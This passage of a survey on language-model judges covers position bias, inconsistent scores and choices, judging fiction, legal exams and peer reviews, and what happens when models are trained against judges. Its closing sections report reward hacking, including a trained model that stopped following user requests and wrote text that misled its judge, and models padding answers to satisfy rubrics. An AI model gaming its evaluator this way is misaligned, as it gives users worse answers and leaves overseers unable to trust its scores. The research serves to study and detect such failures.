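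Many benchmarks struggle to separate models of nearly equal quality partly because they compare every model with a single reference model. If the reference is far stronger than two weak models, both lose nearly every time and the benchmark can't tell them apart. WildBench uses three reference models. On pairs of models within two points of each other, each reference alone gave correlations of −0.429, −0.333 and 0.000, while all three together gave 0.455. The improvement may come from having three times as many comparisons, since mixing reference models on AlpacaEval without adding comparisons gave no consistent benefit.

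Single scores are nearly useless for ordering adjacent entries near the top of a ranking. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed about 350,000 judgments and estimated that one judge would misorder two adjacent systems from the top ten 45% to 49% of the time. The systems differed by only about 0.01 points on a five-point scale, so their order would hardly matter for many purposes, but it would be a mistake to report it as a finding.

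### Position bias and the swap test

The swap test runs each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did. If the judge picks the piece shown first both times, or the piece shown second both times, position has decided the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Shi and colleagues, 2024, not Soumik's paper of the same name) also repeats each prompt without swapping, because a judge that answers at random can also fail the swap test. The study found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two pieces and only weakly on their length.

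Order therefore matters most when the pieces are nearly equal. For a benchmark announced in April 2026, Lech Mazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. Among pairs that got a clear verdict in both orders, the median model changed its choice after the swap in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. Random verdicts would change 50% of the time, so GPT-5.4 must often have been choosing by position.

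Gondara, Novikova and colleagues used the swap to separate the two influences in *The Format is the Filter* (2026). Their judges gave verdicts from +2, meaning that the answer in position A was much better, to −2, meaning that the one in position B was. If q is the judge's preference for a particular answer and b is its preference for position A, then:

verdict with the answer in position A = q + b

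verdict with the answer in position B = −q + b

The average of the two verdicts is b, the effect of position, and half their difference is q, the judge's preference between the answers themselves. If the verdicts are +2 and 0, b and q are both 1, so half of the first verdict came from the answer's position.

On the same 500 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B favoured position B (b averaged −0.33), while Nemotron 3 Nano favoured position A (b averaged +0.89). Yet when both positions held the same answer, DeepSeek called a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen 99.6%. Soumik's test used only identical answers, so it could have missed a bias like this.

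Other studies also find that the direction of position bias varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs of summaries, and that position was the second in 794 of them. With Anand's four pairwise judges, by contrast, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This is more than the median gain of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. Only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled for order.

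Ignoring the order in which the two pieces are shown can also make a judge look worse than it is. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting rankings, includes a calculation in which a judge responds to quality but has a strong position bias. An analysis that left out position estimated the judge's sensitivity to quality at 0.08, when the true value was 1. A judge like this might still be useful if its user measured and corrected for the bias.

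### What swapping cannot repair

An experiment from March and April 2026 shows the limits of averaging the verdicts from both orders. Menon showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 a real transcript of a conversation with an AI and a synthetic one, and asked which looked more realistic. Moving the synthetic transcript from first place to second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet and by 7 to 9 points with Opus.

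Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. Every real transcript had an average rating at least as high as every synthetic one, so going by the ratings, a synthetic transcript should never win a comparison. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, even with the order balanced, the synthetic ones won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet as the judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus.

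Position bias accounts for some of this gap. When each pair is judged in both orders, a verdict that depends on order gives each transcript one win, even if one is much better. If Sonnet picked the second transcript regardless of quality in 43% of pairs and the real one in all the others, the synthetic transcripts would win about 22% of the balanced comparisons. The actual rate was higher, so judging two transcripts together must have made Sonnet less accurate in some other way as well. For Opus, the same calculation gives about 4%, which accounts for most of its gap. The experiment used only ten synthetic and ten real transcripts, but the single ratings in it were clearly more accurate than the comparisons.

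### When scores and choices contradict each other

Like Menon's judges, other judges contradict their own ratings. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted a conflict whenever the scores a judge gave two responses separately implied a different result from its direct choice between them. With scores from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B had a conflict in 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o in 28.0%. These figures include pairs where the judge gave equal scores but then picked a winner. Landesberg's tied pairs suggest that such cases often reflect a coarse scale rather than a real contradiction.

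Pairwise choices can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no best answer. More often, it calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but then prefers A to C. That can be reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are too small to notice, but the difference between A and C is not. Wang and colleagues counted both patterns as failures and found at least one failure in 15.2% of sets of five answers when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and in 24.3% when GPT-4o was.

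Wang and colleagues' fix averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two answers is 4. For the first answer, it gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5. For the second, it gives 60% to 4 and 40% to 3. Using only the most likely score would produce a tie, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang and colleagues took this average on a 100-point scale and converted it back to the original scale.

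For comparisons, they added up each answer's probabilities from both orders. Suppose a judge gives X a 0.55 probability of being better and Y 0.40 when X comes first, then gives X 0.30 and Y 0.60 when Y comes first, with the remainder going to a tie. The totals are 0.85 for X and 1.00 for Y, so Y wins. The usual swap rule calls this pair a tie because the two verdicts disagree.

| Judge | Conflicts between scores and choices | Sets of five with inconsistent choices | Choices matching human-checked labels |
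|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, usual method | 23.3% | 15.2% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, repaired | 14.9% | 4.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o, usual method | 28.0% | 24.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, repaired | 22.6% | 6.0% | 81.5% |

Consistency improved far more than accuracy. Most of the inconsistent choices involved ties, and the repair removes many ties. Much of the gain in consistency would therefore occur even if the new choices were often wrong. The repair also needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

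### Whether to score or compare

Anand makes the strongest statistical case for comparing. Judges differ in how much they like particular systems, and asking more questions does not average this out. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of the scores can therefore rise no higher than:

ceiling = variation between systems / (variation between systems + variation in judges' tastes for them)

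On MT-Bench with a generic rubric, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current judges. When four judges instead compared each system's answers with GPT-4o-mini's, in both orders, the ceiling was 0.986. This experiment covered only 11 systems, but the low end of its margin of error was still 0.934. A high ceiling means the judges agree about which systems are better, but they could still share a bias, such as the preference for markdown described in the previous section.

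Comparing may also strengthen such biases. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features that judges like could flip about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. This counts against comparing, but less than it seems to, because comparing may also raise a judge's sensitivity (R) while lowering its invariance (S).

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, suspects that forcing a choice creates winners where there is no real difference. Two small OpenAI models judged pairs of strong answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. When the judges scored the answers one at a time, the average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but both still picked winners when comparing pairs. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so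 position may have caused some of these disagreements. Landesberg's judge was right about most pairs it had scored equally, so a small gap in scores does not prove that a choice is arbitrary. Without human labels for the 29 questions, we can't tell how many of the choices were correct.

In two other studies, neither format was clearly better. Huang and Zhou used Elo, the chess rating system, to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. Its correlation with human scores was 0.41, almost the same as for single ratings, but the single ratings left 87 of the 232 papers tied for first place. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) also found no significant difference overall. Many of its judges gave every reply the same score, so their scores couldn't be used to choose between replies. But Qwen 2.5 72B, which varied its scores, agreed with people about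 coherence more when scoring (a kappa of 0.353) than when comparing (0.245).

Scoring does not entirely avoid order effects either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu and colleagues found that changing the order of the items in a rubric could change which answer scored highest. This happened for 21% to 38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge they tested.

Comparing two close drafts is usually better than scoring them separately, if the judge sees both orders and may declare a tie. Repeating the comparison reduces the effect of random variation. Yagubyan estimated that the majority of 11 runs would match the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time. Repetition does not help when the verdict depends on the order, because more runs will repeat the same bias. Such a pair is better left undecided or passed to a person. Separate scores are still worth collecting as a check,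 since a judge that scores one draft much higher but picks the other has probably made a mistake in either the scores or the comparison.

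## Where judges and experts disagree about fiction, reviews and professional work

A language model judge that picks the worse of two drafts may have failed to detect the difference between them, or it may have detected it but weighed it differently from the people it stands in for. The standard for a story, a peer review or a legal opinion has to come from people, and different groups apply different standards.

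### Reddit votes as a standard for fiction

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) based *LitBench* on the votes of ordinary readers. Members of the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts post short stories in response to a prompt, and other members vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories that answered the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better.

Votes also depend on things other than the writing, so the researchers filtered the pairs. An early story has more time to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the winner appeared after the loser. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the winner had to lead by at least 25% of its own total. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 test pairs, with stories averaging 550 words, and 43,827 older pairs for training.

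Ten untrained judges saw each pair of stories in both orders and explained their reasoning before choosing one. The table compares six of them with a judge that Fein and colleagues trained on the older pairs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
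| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58.1% |

The trained judge is a reward model that gives each story a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability that readers prefer story A to story B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A wins is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the actual winners get higher probabilities. A second kind of trained judge, which answered only "A" or "B", also reached 78% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 72% when it was trained to write an explanation before answering.

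It is hard to say how far 73% falls short, because Fein and colleagues don't report how often a single attentive reader would agree with the votes. Some of the results could also be close. A story with 14 votes counts as better than one with 10, although five more votes for the second story would have reversed the result. The untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

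The votes do carry information about the writing. A simple model based on a few readable features of the stories predicted 61.2% of results. Introspection, witty dialogue and warm family scenes counted in a story's favour, while long passages of world-building counted against it. The researchers also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, and that some losers were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors were not typical of the losers.

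But a forum's votes also reflect its users' sense of humour, the author's reputation and the time of posting. A quiet story that improves on a second reading would probably do badly there. Some of the prompts tested asked the judge to predict which story Reddit would like more, which is a different question from which story is better. For each family of models, the researchers used whichever prompt gave the highest accuracy.

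The trained judge seems to have learned this forum's preferences rather than how to judge writing in general. On five outside benchmarks, which mostly compare edited versions of machine-written drafts, it scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. Fein and colleagues also had it pick the best and worst of many stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for each of 40 prompts. In an online study with 46 people, readers preferred its best pick only 56.4% of the time. For a writer choosing between two close drafts, its accuracy would probably be well below 78%.

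### What readers and models look for in a story

Critics might have voted differently from Reddit users. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied such differences using five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and swings in mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts the reader would prefer. They used the importance of each feature in that model as a profile of the reader.

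The profiles formed two groups. Surface-focused readers, who were mostly lay people, gave more weight to sentence structure, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. Holistic readers, who were mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes in mood. Literature students appeared in both groups.

The groups also had very different opinions of machine-written fiction, as four of the datasets show.

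| Readers | Human writers | Models | Readers preferred the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

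We can't tell from the table how much of this is due to the readers, because the writers changed too. The business students never compared a model with a *New Yorker* author. The profiles have a similar weakness. Each reader saw texts from only one dataset, and a feature can predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts they saw. Some of the apparent difference between lay readers and experts may therefore come from the difference between film synopses and literary stories.

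Even so, the result gives researchers a reason to be careful about whose ratings they use to validate a judge. If lay readers respond mainly to surface features, a judge that does the same will agree with them well, but that agreement would be weak evidence that it can judge a theme or a plot.

Language models have leanings of their own. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to plan a story by choosing 20 constraints from a list of 200. Each constraint was a short instruction about what the story should contain or how it should read. The list had 50 constraints each for style, events, characters and setting, in random order and without labels.

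Over 2,880 runs, the models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, setting constraints 1.28 times as often, and character constraints about as often. A typical plan would therefore have about seven constraints on style, five on setting and four each on events and characters. Among style constraints, the models most often chose those on tone and mood, and rarely chose instructions to write like a particular author. Telling the models to aim for technical quality or for creativity didn't change how often they chose style.

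At least for GPT-4.1, ease doesn't explain the preference for style over plot. The researchers asked the model to choose the constraints that would make the best story and, separately, those that would be easiest to carry out. When asked about ease, it chose style 11% less often and events 22% more often.

This experiment tested planning, and a model that plans a story around mood might still notice a broken plot when it judges someone else's story. The experiment also didn't compare models with human authors, who might like style constraints just as much. Still, the result suggests testing whether a judge gives more credit for an improvement in tone than for an equally valuable improvement in plot.

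### Why renaming a character leaves the story's structure unchanged

Models also reuse the same names and plots. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 5,000 stories from each of four small models, using bare requests such as "Write a story." Much of the sameness came from 11 words, at least one of which appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5% and "Mara" in 16.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often per word as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

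Changing a character's name from Elias doesn't change the rest of the story, such as his job as a lighthouse keeper. Many characters also have no name to change. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* extracted 88,919 characters from stories by 20 models, and 31% were unnamed or known only by a role.

The similarities also extend beyond stock characters and settings. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) collected 10,272 published short stories and had a model work out a writing prompt that could have led to each one. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from the same prompts. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about each story, such as whether it has subplots and how often it jumps in time.

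| Feature | Human stories | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 38% | 81% |

The researchers left out the questions about style and trained a classifier on the other 257. It distinguished human stories from machine-written ones with a macro-F1 of 93.2%. F1 combines the share of a class's stories that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right, and macro-F1 averages the result over both classes. Models wrote five in six of the stories, so a classifier that labeled every story machine-written would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 45%.

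Russell and colleagues didn't test changing the characters' names, but they did test a more thorough edit. Gemini rewrote clichés, purple prose and other typical machine phrasing in 278 of its own stories, and the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Changing Elias to Tom should disguise a story's structure even less, because the narrator will still explain the lesson and there will still be no subplot. A new name may change a few features, since a name can allude to another book.

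*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) also found that models tend to tie up loose ends and that their characters are more likely to change. However, an unusual structure does not necessarily make a story good, and a story with a single plot can be excellent. StoryScope's features identify who wrote a story rather than measure its quality. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) adds that StoryScope's questions about perspective do not fully capture what literary theorists mean by voice.

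For a judge of plot, renaming a character is a surface edit, while adding a subplot that complicates the ending is a substantive one. A judge of originality might reasonably give a little credit for avoiding "Elias", but much less than for avoiding the lighthouse. StoryScope gives some reason to think that models can identify structure when asked about it directly. People who checked 240 of the model's answers about individual features largely agreed with it (average kappa 0.84). An overall quality score may depend much less on the features a model can identify.

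### A legal exam where fluent answers scored too high

Professional exams allow a more direct test, because examiners often mark style and substance separately. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes about public contracts, and its candidates must write a judgment on an invented case as part of their exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write the judgment from the 2025 exam under the candidates' time limit. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the three scripts, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

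| Script by | Substance, out of 90: examiners / GPT-4o | Style, out of 10: examiners / GPT-4o | Total: examiners / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three scripts that the examiners failed. Its style scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude were within a point of the examiners' scores, but it gave Bielik, a small Polish model, five points more than they did. Most of that difference came from legal terminology, where the examiners gave Bielik 0 out of 5 and GPT-4o gave it 4.

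The examiners and GPT-4o disagreed most about the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The examiners gave every script 0, and GPT-4o gave every script 28. Among other faults, Claude had cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1 had built its analysis around a legal problem that the case didn't contain. For the analysis of the facts, also worth 30 points, GPT-4o gave 25 to 27 and the examiners gave 4 to 8.

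These errors are more serious than uniform generosity, which a school could correct by subtracting the same number of points from every script. GPT-4o overmarked the best script by 51 points and the worst by 77, so its totals differed by only 5 points where the examiners' differed by 29. It also ranked Claude above GPT-4.1, unlike the examiners, so adjusting the pass mark would not recover their order.

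The sample is tiny, with three scripts and one judge, GPT-4o, which is now old. It marked no scripts by human candidates, so we don't know whether it would have recognised a good one. The examiners presumably knew that models had written the scripts, which may have made them stricter, but strictness wouldn't explain Claude's non-existent articles. Good prose affected the examiners too. They said some scripts looked legally sound at first glance, and they found the faults only on a closer reading.

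### Peer reviews in better prose

A peer review can also sound more competent than it is. Conferences and researchers increasingly use language models to rate reviews for qualities such as depth and fairness, and a polished but shallow review might outscore a clumsy but perceptive one. *Judging a Review by its Cover* tested part of this concern with 674 human reviews of machine learning papers and six rewrites of each, which kept the reviewer's points but changed the wording. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 measures, taken from four earlier projects, that were all supposed to assess a review's content.

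The researchers calculated the change in score for each rewrite on every measure. They used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the scores moved consistently up or down, and an equivalence test to check whether the average change was negligible, defined as less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. The scores moved consistently on 23 of the 29 measures, and the average change was negligible on only seven. One measure was in both groups because its change was consistent but negligible.

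| Measure | Scale | Average change | Standard deviation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (RottenReviews) | 0–100 | +5.57 | 5.15 |
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.38 | 0.41 |
| Analytical depth (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −1.19 | 0.78 |
| Number of insights (ReviewEval) | No upper limit | −0.36 | 5.29 |
| Actionability (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.001 | 0.07 |

Rewriting the reviews in better prose raised most of the scores from three of the projects but lowered those from ScholarPeer. This may be because ScholarPeer compares each review with a human-written one, and the rewrites sounded less like the human one. In both cases, the judge responded to something other than the reviewer's points.

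The seven steadier measures mostly concern specific content, such as whether a review criticises the paper or discusses its methods. But the number of insights, which barely changed on average, had a standard deviation of more than five, so rewording a single review could easily change the count by several. Some of this variation may come from randomness in the judge. The actionability score was steady both on average and for individual reviews.

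The evidence for surface bias is good but has limits. When people compared 50 pairs, 94% of their verdicts were that the original and the rewrite would give an author equivalent feedback. A clearer review can still be more useful, so a small rise in its constructiveness score might be fair. The significance tests also treated the 4,044 rewrites as independent, although each review appears six times. This makes the results look more certain than they are, but matters little for the largest changes. A bigger limitation is that the rewrites kept each review's depth the same, so the experiment tests whether scores stay the same when only the surface changes, not whether the judge would detect a shallow review.

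### Judges of code and contracts

Software developers often choose between two pieces of code that both seem to work, so their preferences are a useful test of judgment. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) introduced TRACE, a method for comparing developers' choices with those of language model judges. It first measures how often each judge prefers the same code as the developers.

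To find out why the judges and developers differ, language models and people list the ways in which pairs of code samples differ, and a language model merges similar items into one rubric. The researchers then fit one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, with a coefficient for every rubric item. Unlike a single agreement figure, these coefficients can show which features the judge and the developers value differently. For example, if the coefficient for "includes a long explanation" is 0.5 for a judge and −0.2 for the developers, the judge is rewarding long explanations that the developers dislike.

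The researchers acknowledge that the rubric is a diagnostic tool, not a definition of good code. If it omits an important quality, TRACE may attribute that quality's influence to something else. A developer's preference also doesn't prove that a program is better, since the developer may choose the tidier of two programs and overlook a bug. A judge that disagreed because it had found the bug would unfairly lose marks.

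Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes cases where the judge was much more clearly wrong. One contract clause contained a stray semicolon and an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal. An AI agent correctly identified the illegal term as the main problem, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. A human expert reviewing the verdict said the judge had treated a typo as more important than a three-year commitment.

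Three other cases involved software, which the judge and human experts scored from 1 to 5. One program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash under a steady load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the expert gave it 1. Another program had a similar fault in its user interface, and the judge gave it 4 while the expert gave it 2. The third program contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described its error handling as "defensive".

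In the first two cases, the judge may have missed the faults because the programs looked good. In the last one, it clearly noticed the error handling but mistook it for a strength. Asking a judge to read more carefully would not correct that kind of mistake.

Wahi chose these anecdotes from months of work to illustrate particular failures, so they don't show how often a judge ranks a cosmetic fault above a serious one. Wahi also found mistakes in the answer keys used in the same project, and a faulty key might explain the semicolon verdict. To measure the problem, a researcher could plant one trivial and one serious fault in each of several hundred documents and ask both judges and experts which fault matters more.

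### Judges compared with crowdworkers

A model that judges less well than experts can still do better than the people who would otherwise do the job. Many companies rely on crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay and often have no special training. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had models and crowdworkers look for poor texts among the output of language models. The task was difficult for both, but the models did better overall.

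This result counts in favour of judges, especially since bad outputs are becoming rare and a developer may have to search through many good ones to find them. It doesn't conflict with the Polish exam, where the comparison was with specialists who knew the law, and it doesn't show that models can rank two good texts. Panels of frontier models also agreed with the developers' own judgments of poor quality more closely than panels of cheaper models did.

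## What happens when a system is trained or revised to please a judge

A judge that slightly favours headings does little harm if it grades a piece of work once. The harm can grow when a system produces thousands of pieces, a judge scores them, and the system shifts toward whatever scored well. Training makes this shift by changing the model itself, while revision leaves the model unchanged and uses a program that keeps the best-scoring drafts and prompts the model for new versions of them.

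### How a small preference takes over

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts. Half have headings, and the judge adds 0.2 points to each of those. Only 20 repair a flaw in the argument, because that is hard. The judge adds a full point for a repair it detects, but it detects only 30% of them, about the rate at which Chen and colleagues' judges detected overreaching claims.

| Feature | Drafts with it | Drafts rewarded for it | Extra points each | Total extra points |
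|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 500 | 500 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Repaired argument | 20 | 6 | 1.0 | 6 |

Headings earn nearly 17 times as many points in total as repairs, although the judge gives a repair it detects five times as many points as a heading. Even if the judge detected every repair, repairs would earn only 20 points in total. Training would therefore push the model mainly toward adding headings. Once every draft has headings, they no longer help one draft beat another, and repairs can begin to affect which draft wins, unless the model finds another easy edit that the judge rewards.

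All the training experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that can magnify small preferences. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the method compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (answer's score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If four answers score 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if they had scored 5, 5, 5 and 9. When the answers differ only in formatting, a judge's preference of a tenth of a point is therefore enough to decide what the model learns from them.

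### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compared judges that score an answer immediately with judges that reason first, on tasks without checkable answers. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their standard of quality. To make the judges, they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples. They had first trained most of the reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. They then used the judges' scores to train three other models for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, gpt-oss-120b scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

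Most of the models trained with a judge that did not reason eventually earned that judge's top score of 9, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score goes up but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. With larger judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell in every case.

Models trained with judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. The scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The table shows how well five of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before they were used to train any models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

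| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Models' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning not learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | Kept rising |

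A judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict what happened in training. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to reward hacking, even though gpt-oss-120b had written the judge's rubrics. One likely reason is that training leads a model to produce answers unlike any in the fixed set.

The rising scores were also misleading. The researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The model had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this behaviour did not help. The same outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The small Llama model scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two models did worse on this benchmark.

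Both kinds of judge therefore led to reward hacking, but the evaluator failed to detect it with the reasoning judges. The evaluator was not fully independent of these judges, which had learned from its reasoning and may have shared its blind spots. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, so at least some of these weaknesses are common to several models. The researchers discovered the problem only by reading the outputs.

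### Training against a rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained models to meet medical and scientific rrubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, also graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. On medical questions, both judges' scores for an 8B model rose until about step 240. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges would produce a steady gap, so it cannot explain why their scores moved in opposite directions.

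Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion would not always raise the score. Late in training, this raised Claude's average score on science from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But the ordinary run peaked at 67.5% near step 200, so stopping there would have worked better. Knowing when to stop requires at least occasional checks by a better judge than the one used for training.

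Using a better judge also improves training, but it cannot make up for a poor rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as training judges. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

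They then asked the same three models to compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained by GPT-OSS-120B. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, so adding material usually raised the score, even if some of it was wrong. The evaluators were again language models, but a bias toward long answers can't explain why they preferred the shorter originals.

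### A search for biases in a reward model

Finding such weaknesses before training starts would be useful. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for features that raise a reward model's score but make answers worse according to a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major benchmark for reward models at the time. One language model read answers with their rewards and suggested features that might explain the high ones. Another added each feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible. The program kept the most promising features, generated variations on them and tested again.

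The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, 10 of which held up on new prompts. The strangest was putting three spaces between words. In answers to questions about politics, this raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on which model rewrote the answers. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 points means the reward model gives the badly spaced version a 77% chance of being the better answer. Claude preferred that version in only 2% of pairs.

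The effect also depended heavily on the topic. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.37 points when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory but lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails. As with Popov's filenames, the effects largely canceled out, averaging 0.07 points over all 20 topics.

A model might never learn to use triple spaces in answers about politics, because none of the sampled answers contained them and training can't reward something the model never does. A less striking bias may be more dangerous if it favors something the model already does. For example, about 5.5% of answers to questions about the model's own consciousness already explained terms in brackets. Adding such explanations raised the reward by 1.5 to 2.2 points, although Claude usually preferred the answers without them. Invented details about fictitious events raised the reward by 2.52 points, but Claude preferred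 the answers with them in only 16% of pairs. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known flaws a model exploits when it trains against a particular judge.

Some of the 10 biases are debatable. One is suggesting that users distressed by a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional, which many people would consider reasonable. Claude's preferences set the standard, and the researchers then removed candidates they thought people would not mind.

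### Two cases where the judge helped

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, used a judge to guide revision without any training. Their system split each task into yes-or-no requirements. GPT-4.1-nano wrote four solutions, GPT-4o checked them against the requirements, and GPT-4.1-nano revised the better ones using GPT-4o's comments. After three rounds, 95% of answers met every instruction on the InfoBench benchmark, compared with 72% for a single attempt. Narrow requirements leave less room for general impressions, but a judge without the source material still can't check whether an added detail is true. The gains on two of the other benchmarks are less convincing because the judge also gave the final marks.

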